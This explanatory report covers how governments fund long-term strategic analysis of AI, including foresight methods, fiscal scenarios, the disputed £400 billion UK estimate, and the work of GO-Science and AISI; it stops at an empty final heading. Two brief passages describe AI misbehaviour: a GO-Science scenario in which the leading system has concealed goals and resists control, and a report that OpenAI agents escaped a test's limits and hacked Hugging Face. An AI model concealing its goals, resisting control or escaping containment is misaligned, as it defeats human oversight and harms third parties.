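# Government funding for long-term strategic analysis of AI and its effects on society

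## What is long-term strategic analysis of AI, and how do governments pay for it?

Long-term strategic analysis of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how the technology may develop over roughly the next five to thirty years, how it could affect work, security and public institutions, and what choices a government would then face. Analysts do this work to inform the ministers and legislators who make the decisions. "Long-term" means beyond the current electoral and budget cycle, so the definition includes a study of how AI could affect the tax base in 2040 but not a study of its effect on next year's unemployment figures.

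Governments funded this kind of analysis for other technologies well before they funded it for AI. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and a year later the Pentagon founded its Office of Net Assessment (ONA), which compares American military strengths and weaknesses with those of rivals over long periods. In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and cabinet, has run a long series of Foresight projects. The Treasury and the science department set up an AI Economics Institute (AIEI) in June 2026. Officials tend to call the work "futures" or "foresight", but GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) defines futures as the systematic thinking and foresight as the use of particular methods to do it.

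### Boundaries

Technical AI research produces better systems or a better understanding of how they work, while strategic analysts study how those systems may affect a country. The two are easily confused because they often share a budget heading. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the US National Science and Technology Council, lists "long-term investments in AI research" as one priority and work on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI as another. In the first, "long-term" refers to the time a laboratory needs before its research produces useful results. Only the work on implications is close to strategic analysis, and it combines the study of society with the engineering of better-behaved systems.

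Safety testers, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examine what a particular model can do now, for example whether it can help someone break into a network. Strategic analysts may use a series of these results as evidence of where capabilities are heading, but their job is to work out what a government should do if AI gets there. Regulators write and enforce binding rules. An analyst can set out what different licensing schemes would cost and whom they would burden, but has no power to impose them.

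The line between strategic analysis and routine statistics is less sharp. Government analysts mostly use data to explain what has already happened, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*, while foresight methods deal with changes the data cannot yet show. Official forecasts fall between the two. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) points out that most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable as the system changes. A fifty-year projection in which wages' share of the economy halves is strategic analysis, even when it comes from the same economists who produce five-year revenue forecasts as ordinary fiscal work.

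### Methods

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know what happens to income tax if AI does a large share of paid work by 2040. The stakes are easy to see: individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of US federal revenue in 2024, by the count of Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study from the RAND research institute. (That figure somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, because Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends and capital gains.)

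Horizon scanning usually comes early because it needs the least agreement about what the problem is. Scanners read journals, the trade press, foreign newspapers and researchers' social media for weak signals, which are early signs of change that may come to nothing. In the procedure that GO-Science recommends, ten people each write one page a week for six weeks. The team then sorts the 60 pages by likelihood and impact, and includes perhaps four to eight drivers of change in a report. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that scanners could use. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by a relative 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI. By August 2026 the same economists put the gap with their peers at 19 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in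 Denmark, but no strong link to which firms had adopted the technology. A scanner would record both findings. The scan gives the ministry a list of things to watch, but not an estimate of revenue.

To build scenarios, workshop participants pick two important, independent uncertainties, combine them to get four possible futures, and describe each one, generally looking at least ten to twenty years ahead. Price and Suresh's two uncertainties were whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or something close to cost. Under monopoly, most of the lost wages turn into profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If AI is cheap, prices and profit margins fall, and corporate tax receipts may fall with them. Even if workers find similar jobs, the shock to tax revenue is equivalent to a recession.

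Officials can then test an existing policy against each scenario to see where it fails, which is known as policy stress-testing. Once the scenarios exist, GO-Science allows at most two hours and up to 16 people for the exercise. It produces a set of contingency plans.

People who write scenarios usually don't assign probabilities to them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, ran four AI scenarios through thirty years of US budget projections and called assigning them probabilities "exceedingly difficult". A ministry that wants probabilities has to ask forecasters. In a Delphi exercise, the older way to survey experts, a dozen or more of them answer several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and end with a ranked list of issues. Karger and colleagues instead asked for numerical forecasts from academic economists,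 staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. Each respondent forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, then did so again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

The average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress. If progress were rapid, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists expected annual growth of 3.5 per cent and a fall in labour force participation from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. That would be a large change, but more than half of adults would still be working or looking for work ten years after the date in the ministry's question. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so tracking AI more closely may not settle the matter. A private foundation, Open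 Philanthropy, paid for the research, although the study's lead author works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

None of these forecasts is a tax figure. For that the ministry needs an economic model, and Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has modelled nearly this question in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In its scenario wages and salaries fall from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 per cent in 2075-76, profits rise to fill the gap, and GDP itself does not change. The average tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits. The loss of revenue follows directly:

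20 per cent of GDP × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8 per cent of GDP

This matches the OBR's result, a tax take nearly 4 points of GDP below its baseline. At the same rates, income tax and National Insurance (the British payroll tax) would together halve, from about 18 per cent of GDP to about 9, but higher revenue from taxes on profits would offset rather more than half of that loss. The OBR gives no figure for 2040. The net loss by 2040-41 would be under 1 per cent of GDP if the wage share fell in a straight line, or the full 3.8 per cent if the whole shift happened by then.

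Models with different assumptions produce different results, sometimes with the opposite sign. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) assume that AI raises growth, and project up to $216 billion of extra US federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour kept its share of income. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* covers six scenarios for an average rich country, with ten-year revenues ranging from roughly flat to 15 per cent lower.

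Whether AI will reduce labour's share of income is disputed. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technology, and that governments should not change the tax base. History gives that view some support. Labour's share of British income has stayed near 55 per cent since the mid-1980s, even as computers spread, and the OBR's baseline assumes no change. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes the opposite possibility, a hypothetical economy in which AI-run companies reinvest most of their surplus and so show little taxable profit. The 27 per cent rate on profits would then collect very little.

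Conventional assumptions about future policy can affect fiscal projections as much as any assumption about AI. In the mildest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, faster growth leaves US federal debt lower by 39 per cent of GDP after thirty years. Only 2 of those 39 points come from extra revenue relative to GDP. Thirty come from public spending that, under current law and the standard projection method, lags behind national income, and they doubt that future politicians would let it lag. Similarly, the OBR estimates that if British governments raised personal tax thresholds in line with prices rather than earnings, income tax would rise from 12 to 18 per cent of GDP over the same half-century, before any effect on people's willingness to work. That increase is larger than the net loss in the OBR's AI scenario.

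Technology assessment is the broadest of the methods and usually serves a legislature. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts that the 1972 act creating OTA called for early indications of the "probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. An assessment team would combine evidence from the models above with testimony from tax authorities, employers and unions, and would examine which households and regions lose as well as the effect on revenue. Its report would set out the consequences of options such as heavier taxes on consumption or wealth, or a new tax on the use of AI, and leave the choice to elected members. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, has a similar framework for judging national competitiveness in AI, in which analysts choose the outcomes that matter, find indicators, analyse the data and then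 present policy options.

### Ways of paying

Governments pay for such work in five main ways. They differ most in who chooses the question and who can end the funding.

| Way of paying | Who sets the questions | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | Ministers and senior officials | The department, without a vote |
| Office of the legislature | Committees and the office's governing board | The legislature, in its budget |
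| Research grants | The funding agency picks the theme; researchers propose the question | The agency, or whoever sets the agency's budget |
| Commissioned study | The client, in the contract | The client, who need not order another |
| Shared international panel | Member governments together | Each government, for its own share |

A unit inside a government department is closest to the decisions but has the least protection, since the person who receives an unwelcome answer may also control its budget. GO-Science's Technology Insights, Futures and Foresight team, whose job is to spread long-term thinking across government, is one example, and AIEI is another. Britain's OBR is a partial exception. The Treasury supplies its budget, but Parliament has given it a statutory duty to examine the public finances and wide discretion over the content of its annual report, and the Treasury has to respond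 to what it publishes, as the OBR explains in its foreword.

Legislatures set up their own offices to avoid depending on the executive's experts. At the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a committee chair could request a study, either for the majority or at the request of the senior minority member. OTA's board, which had equal numbers from each party, could also request one. A legislature can also assign a study to an existing office. A June 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Workforce Impact Study Act of 2026*, would direct the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study AI's effects on American workers within one year of enactment.

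A government that funds research through grants gives up most of its control over the question. An agency announces a theme, researchers propose projects, and reviewers choose among them, so a grant-holder may study something no minister would have asked about. The findings also arrive on an academic timetable, and nobody has to turn them into choices for a government. A commissioned study has a defined question, a fee and a delivery date. British departments can hire from a list of 35 approved suppliers of futures work, according to GO-Science. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences has worked in a similar way since 1863, when Congress chartered it to investigate any scientific subject on request, with the government covering its expenses. Once the client has the report, no one has to keep it up to date.

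The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the familiar model for an international panel. Member governments agree on the outline of each report and contribute voluntarily to a common fund, and scientists write the reports. If one country withdraws, the panel loses that country's funding but does not necessarily close. The drawback is that many governments have to agree on which questions to ask.

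### Budget terms

In the United States, a government body needs two separate acts of Congress to function: an authorisation, which creates it and defines its powers, and an appropriation, which funds it, usually for one year at a time. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it, so the office still exists in law, with no staff or budget. Similarly, a law that "establishes" an AI foresight office, or even authorises a sum for it, provides no money until Congress passes an appropriation.

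A multi-year settlement fixes a budget for several years. The British Treasury agrees these settlements with departments in its spending reviews, although Parliament still votes on the money each year. A settlement protects only the department's total budget, so a minister can cut a small analytical unit before the settlement ends to fund something more urgent.

A sunset clause ends a body or a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators often attach one to a temporary commission, which gives it a clear deadline and a reason to finish. Once the clause takes effect, the body no longer exists in law, so its supporters have to pass a new law before they can ask for money. An office that has only lost its appropriation can reopen as soon as a budget includes it again.

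## Why should public money pay for it?

Four arguments support public funding. Markets produce too little analysis that everyone can use. The companies that know most about AI also have a financial stake in what analysts conclude. Policies such as retraining and tax reform take years to prepare, so a government has to start before the need is obvious. And a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when nobody yet knows what it will do. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and only the one about preparation leads to an estimate of what a study is worth.

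### A public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and if nobody can easily exclude people who haven't paid. A published projection of the tax base in 2040 has both properties. Town councils, pension funds and trade unions can all use it without adding to its cost, and none has to pay. Each would gain too little from the study to commission it alone, so each does better by waiting for someone else to do so. A consultancy could sell the projection to subscribers, but it would then have to keep the findings from everybody else, including most of the people they concern.

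The argument applies to some questions more than others. A chip maker will pay for a forecast of demand for AI chips because it can act on the answer before its competitors do. No company has a similar reason to study what happens to income tax if wages shrink, since no company bears that loss. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022), a submission to the White House from a US research group, gives other examples of private interests conflicting with the public interest. Social media companies use AI to raise engagement even when that promotes extremist content, and rival militaries may each adopt unsafe AI because they fear each other. The institute urged the government to invest in AI governance research that examines the technology in detail. It does such research itself, so it might benefit from that funding.

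Companies give away a good deal of analysis of AI, usually as marketing or lobbying, but analysis from organisations with no commercial interest in it is harder to find. In June 2023 the consultancy KPMG released *Productivity boost from Generative AI could add £31 billion of GDP*, which covers AI systems that produce text, images and computer code. KPMG expected little or no direct effect on about 60 per cent of the 412 occupations it examined. A month later Google published an estimate for the UK, covering much the same technology, that was 13 times as large.

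### Companies' information and the £400 billion figure

An AI company knows how its unreleased models perform, what its customers use them for and how fast its costs are falling. A finance ministry that wants to project employment can see very little of this. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described a similar gap in its comments on certification, where only people inside a firm know whether it meets a standard. A university or think tank can only ask companies for such information, but a government can negotiate for access, as AIEI has done through data agreements, and a legislature can compel disclosure.

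The same companies earn more if governments expect AI to bring growth and prepare the way for it. Some may also gain from alarm, if it makes their products look powerful or leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. One British statistic shows how a company-funded estimate can become an official one.

In *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), commissioned by Google, the research consultancy Public First estimated that generative AI could create more than £400 billion in value for the British economy by 2030, equivalent to annual growth of 2.6 per cent. Its researchers took a US database of 17,000 work tasks and had a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. They weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation and matched the US occupations to British ones. Based on the history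 of earlier technologies, they assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years, so the 2030 figure depends heavily on how much of it arrives in the first seven. The estimate leaves out the harm to some jobs and businesses, as HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report* pointed out.

The report also contained Google's policy suggestions, including more public investment in research and computing, and assessments that would make regulators consider the benefits of innovation. Public First wrote that Google had supplied no additional data and did not endorse the estimates. Yet Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland repeated the £400 billion figure in the foreword, and Google's announcement, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), featured it with the qualification "under the right conditions". Because Google supplied only the money, the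 episode is evidence that the company had a stake in the conclusion, but not that it had better information.

In January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan repeated the £400 billion estimate, and other official documents then cited the plan. A press release from Skills England, the government's skills agency, credited the estimate to the plan alone, although the agency's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) named the Google report.

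By November 2025 ministers had a much lower estimate. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the science department, said AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to output in 2030, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reproduces her answer. The department published its calculations on 28 January 2026. On the same day, a Skills England blog post still referred to AI's potential to add £400 billion (Smith, *AI Skills Boost*, 2026).

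Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow AI minister, asked in October 2026 what evidence supported the £400 billion figure. In a reply recorded in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named the Google-commissioned report and gave a central government estimate of £120 billion. He called the government's estimates "hugely uncertain". *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) notes that he did not withdraw the £400 billion figure.

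The department's method is in the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training programme. It starts from an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth for a decade. In the middle case, productivity ends up 10.1 per cent higher in 2034. The department assumed that the gain would arrive in step with adoption, which rises from 5 per cent in 2024 to 19.2 per cent in 2030 and 47 per cent in 2034. By 2030 adoption has therefore reached 40.8 per cent of its final level, and the economy has had the same share of the gain:

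10.1 per cent × 40.8 per cent = 4.1 per cent

4.1 per cent × £2,840 billion = £117 billion

The £2,840 billion is the department's projection of gross value added, a measure of output close to GDP. Against that base, £400 billion would be a gain of 14 per cent by 2030, which is more than the department's fastest scenario reaches by 2034. (The comparison is rough, because Public First estimated "value" from generative AI and the department estimated output from AI adoption.)

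The government's figure may still be too low. It assumes that AI will not improve significantly, and AI has improved a great deal since the OECD published the underlying paper in June 2025. A commercial stake also doesn't explain the whole gap between the government's figure and the one ministers had quoted before, since KPMG sells advice on technology too and its figure was lower than both. But for most of 2025 ministers were quoting a figure paid for by a company with an interest in the policy, and they had no published estimate of their own to compare it with. It is unclear whether any spending decision depended on the difference.

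### Time to prepare

Retraining is slow even when a government has decided to do it. In June 2025 the British prime minister announced a programme to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. By January 2026 the UK government had counted 1,001,147 completed courses, including introductory ones and some that partner companies gave their own staff. At that pace the programme would reach 10 million workers in 2031, and only if nobody took more than one course. Officials also have to know what to teach. A course in using AI tools may help an accountant whose job is changing, but it helps much less if the job is about to disappear.

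Tax reform also takes a long time to prepare. A government that wanted to shift taxation from wages towards profits, consumption or wealth would have to consult, legislate, build new collection systems and give companies notice.

These delays are a reason to act early, but they don't by themselves justify paying for analysis. A study is useful only if its result could change what the government does. Economists measure this as the value of information, which is how much a study is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

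Suppose that a government puts the probability of rapid job loss from AI at 0.2. If it happens and the government has not prepared, the country loses £30 billion. Preparing costs £5 billion and cuts that loss to £10 billion. Without a study, the expected costs are:

Waiting: 0.2 × £30bn = £6bn

Preparing: £5bn + 0.2 × £10bn = £7bn

The government should wait, at an expected cost of £6 billion. With perfect foresight, it would prepare only if the job loss was coming, at an expected cost of 0.2 × (£5bn + £10bn) = £3 billion. Perfect foresight is therefore worth the difference, £3 billion.

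A real study will make mistakes. Suppose it gives a warning in 70 per cent of cases where job loss is coming and a false alarm in 20 per cent of cases where it isn't, and the government prepares whenever it gets a warning.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then job loss | 0.14 | £15bn | £2.1bn |
| False alarm | 0.16 | £5bn | £0.8bn |
| No warning, then job loss | 0.06 | £30bn | £1.8bn |
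| No warning, no job loss | 0.64 | £0 | £0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | £4.7bn |

The expected cost falls from £6 billion to £4.7 billion, so the study is worth £1.3 billion. If ministers act on only one such study in five, its value drops to £260 million. If it arrives too late for them to prepare, it is worth nothing. A £10 million study that arrives in time would pay for itself if ministers acted on one such study in 130.

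The result depends on how likely the government thought job loss was before the study. Preparing saves £20 billion if job loss comes and costs £5 billion either way, so it is worthwhile once the probability of job loss passes 0.25. A warning from the study raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.47, which justifies preparing, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 0.09. If the government had started below about 0.09, even a warning would have left the probability under 0.25, and it should have ignored the study. If it had started above about 0.47, it should have prepared whatever the study found. Even when the stakes are high, analysis is worth buying only if its findings could change the decision.

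### Steering a technology early

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) gave the classic account of why timing matters. To avoid a technology's harms, a society has to know about them and be able to change the technology, and it can rarely do both at once. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

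Early on, people know little about a technology's effects because it is still changing. The effects become visible only as people deploy it widely and build it into economic and social life, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article. By then the technology is harder to control because of entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. For example, a health service buying its first AI system to read scans can put almost any condition in the contract. If ten years later it no longer trains radiologists, it will have to accept the supplier's terms.

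Advocates of foresight often use the Collingridge dilemma to argue for studying a technology's effects early. But Collingridge himself doubted that better prediction would solve the problem. He wanted governments to make decisions that would be easy to reverse or correct when they turned out to be wrong. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers on responsible innovation often cite him but rarely engage with his arguments in depth.

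To test his advice on the invented example, suppose the government could recover £3 billion of the £5 billion it spends on preparation if the job loss didn't come. Preparing at once would then cost an expected £4.6 billion, slightly less than the £4.7 billion expected when the government relied on the study and could recover nothing. Adding the study would still help, but because flexibility partly substitutes for foresight, the study's value would fall from £1.3 billion to about £0.4 billion.

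A government that followed Collingridge's advice would still need analysts to find out which choices will be hard to undo, what it would cost to keep alternatives open, and which early signs should prompt a change of course. His dilemma supports paying for that kind of study much more than it supports paying for detailed predictions of what AI will do to society.

### How much is it worth to reduce the risk?

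Economists have also estimated what society should pay to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took the development of AI as given and modelled a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then people can consume their income or spend some of it on making the disaster less likely. At the best level of spending,

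share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

"Effectiveness" is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. For a rough estimate, Jones assumed an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which is around 180 times annual consumption per person. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 1.8 per cent, so it could be worth spending nearly 2 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk.

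Jones's full model gives larger numbers. In the baseline case, he assumed that spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He also assumed that people care only about their own lives, not about future generations. He then changed one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
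|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed.

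Jones compares the results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He admits that the analogy is limited and that nobody has shown 4 per cent was the right amount. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model and finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even at the low risk estimates it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But the paper's comparison assumes that the payment makes AI completely safe, so the 10 per cent is what complete safety would be worth if someone could supply it.

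Both models estimate the value of reducing risk, not the value of analysis. In Jones's model, spending lowers the chance of extinction through an assumed formula, with no research needed to find out how. His percentages therefore can't justify the budget of a foresight unit. They do suggest where research might matter, because his answer ranges from zero to a large share of national income depending on whether the spending works. By the reasoning in the job-loss example, learning more about whether it works could be very valuable, but Jones did not calculate how valuable.

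### Objections

Many people doubt that anyone can usefully forecast AI's effects ten or thirty years ahead, and past long-range forecasts give them some reason to. Forecasts by KPMG and Public First, made within a month of each other, differed by a factor of 13. In the job-loss example, a study with a 70 per cent hit rate has no value if it raises false alarms more than 52 per cent of the time, and some real studies may well be that inaccurate.

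A government that refuses to look ahead still has to make assumptions, however. A treasury that borrows for thirty years has to assume something about future wages, even if only that their share of income stays the same. An analyst can test a plan against several futures without knowing which will happen, but preparing for all of them is usually too expensive, so a minister still has to judge which are likelier. The sceptics' objections to precise long-range predictions are good, but they apply less strongly to research into how a policy would fail.

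Another objection is that philanthropists already pay. Open Philanthropy funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists that centre alongside Singularity University, which aimed to speed up the use of AI and other technologies and whose corporate founders included Google, Cisco and Nokia. Private money has supported both worry and enthusiasm about AI, but in each case the funders chose the cause. They can also stop paying at any time, and they have no power to see tax records or make a ministry answer questions. The objection is a good one where researchers need only public data and a few salaries, because government money may replace a grant that someone else would have made.

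The objection that governments fund the conclusions they want is harder to answer. Ministers who face an election have reason to prefer good news. In its press release on expanding its AI training programme, the UK government advertised a gain of "up to £140 billion", the top of its own range, and promised to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The department that made the promise also produced the estimate. Its explainer includes a calculation of how much AI could add to output, but no matching figure for the jobs that could be lost.

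Publishing the department's calculations helps people check them. Anyone can put a slower rate of adoption into its five equations and get a lower number, and Spencer got his answer about the £400 billion within 17 days of asking. But a department that publishes its calculations can still choose to study only the benefits. Preventing this requires someone other than the minister to be able to set the question, as the OBR can.

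## What have civilian departments built?

Britain has three civilian bodies that study where AI may be heading. All three are part of the executive, so ministers and officials control their budgets. GO-Science writes scenarios. AISI tests AI models, and in November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister about the direction of the technology. AIEI, the newest, studies AI's effects on jobs, productivity and growth.

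### Scenarios for 2030

Between April and September 2023, as the government prepared to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and wrote a paper on the risks that future systems might pose. One problem GO-Science identified was that there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was dangerous. The paper became an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that carried a notice saying it did not represent government policy.

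GO-Science also worked with more than 70 experts on five scenarios for AI in 2030. The full version, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, did not come out until April 2025. AI had changed so much that GO-Science replaced it 14 months later.

The replacement, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes how the team built the first set. Instead of the usual two uncertainties, GO-Science used five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how well countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. Because they voted for variety, their choice doesn't indicate which future is most likely, and GO-Science didn't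 estimate probabilities.

For the 2026 set, the team separated the effect on jobs from the extent of adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. It also rewrote all the evidence and the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
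| Open Frontier | Similar, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier | Considerable losses | Attacks generally outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new jobs | Allies share standards, and systems are mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Similar, but two US companies dominate | Only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Systems generally work as intended |
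| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | The leading system has concealed goals and resists control |

Policymakers can learn most by comparing scenarios in which AI is about equally capable. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's job. In the first, employers keep people involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In the second, they don't, unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad. A minister could not predict which scenario was coming just by looking at how fast AI was improving.

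Some of the economics is less secure. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both have very heavy job losses, but their growth rates differ sharply. In Transformation Economy, weak consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth AI would otherwise bring, while in Take-Off, an investment boom and luxury spending push growth to the levels of the post-war boom. Both outcomes are possible, but they rest on the scenario writers' judgement. GO-Science acknowledges that automation's effect on growth is a major uncertainty and refers readers to modelling under way at AIEI.

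The scenarios' horizon has also shortened, from seven years to less than five, so the main narratives no longer count as long-term analysis. Each scenario does have a brief outlook to 2040. In two of them, GO-Science expects machines to do a large share of physical work by then and warns that tax revenues could fall unless governments reform the economy. The finance ministry in the earlier example would learn which way income tax revenue might move, but not by how much.

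Even scenarios that look only as far as 2030 are hard to keep up to date. GO-Science cited an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. GO-Science had tried to keep the scenarios from becoming outdated by describing broad outcomes in 2030 instead of particular models' abilities.

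The scenarios are surprisingly frank for a government publication. GO-Science wrote that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene, at a time when ministers were promising to make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. This was probably easier because the report is labelled as not a statement of policy, and because the scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so none of them shows a minister's plan failing. That omission also makes the scenarios useful for stress-testing a department's own plans. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

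The scenarios' effect is harder to judge. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that departments have used the first set to stress-test policies, but she gives no example of a policy that changed. GO-Science wants the new set to become a shared baseline across government. That would stop departments from planning for incompatible futures, but any mistake in the baseline could spread to all of them.

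### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its job was to test advanced models, carry out basic research on safety, and share what it learned with other governments and researchers. Its original remit covered the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems, and harm to society, including bias and misinformation.

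In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child abuse. He also said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change moved AISI further from the study of society, but not completely. Its researchers have since published experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, and AISI features them on its website. But unfair decisions by public bodies, which can build up over many years without any attack, no longer have an obvious place in AISI's work.

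AISI's planned budget was £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £306 million over five years. That is a 9 per cent cut followed by a freeze, and inflation would reduce the budget's real value further. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million. AISI gives part of its money to outside researchers as grants.

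Most of this funding pays for testing, but repeated tests can show which scenario the world is moving toward. For example, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, open-weight models are about 18 months behind the frontier, while in its Open Frontier scenario the gap has narrowed significantly. For hacking, at least, the world in 2026 looked more like Open Frontier. A government that took this result seriously would assume that after a dangerous ability appeared in a company's model, it had only a few months before the ability spread to anyone with enough computing power.

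AISI can do such work only if companies let it test their models, because it has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026 the White House asked American AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The interruption showed that a foreign government could cut off AISI's main source of information even when the companies were willing to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should depend less on early access and do more to develop the British market for checking AI systems.

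Members of Parliament had already begun to question the voluntary approach. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The AI Security Institute offered to help companies agree on better practices, which could later become formal standards, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

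### The letter to the prime minister

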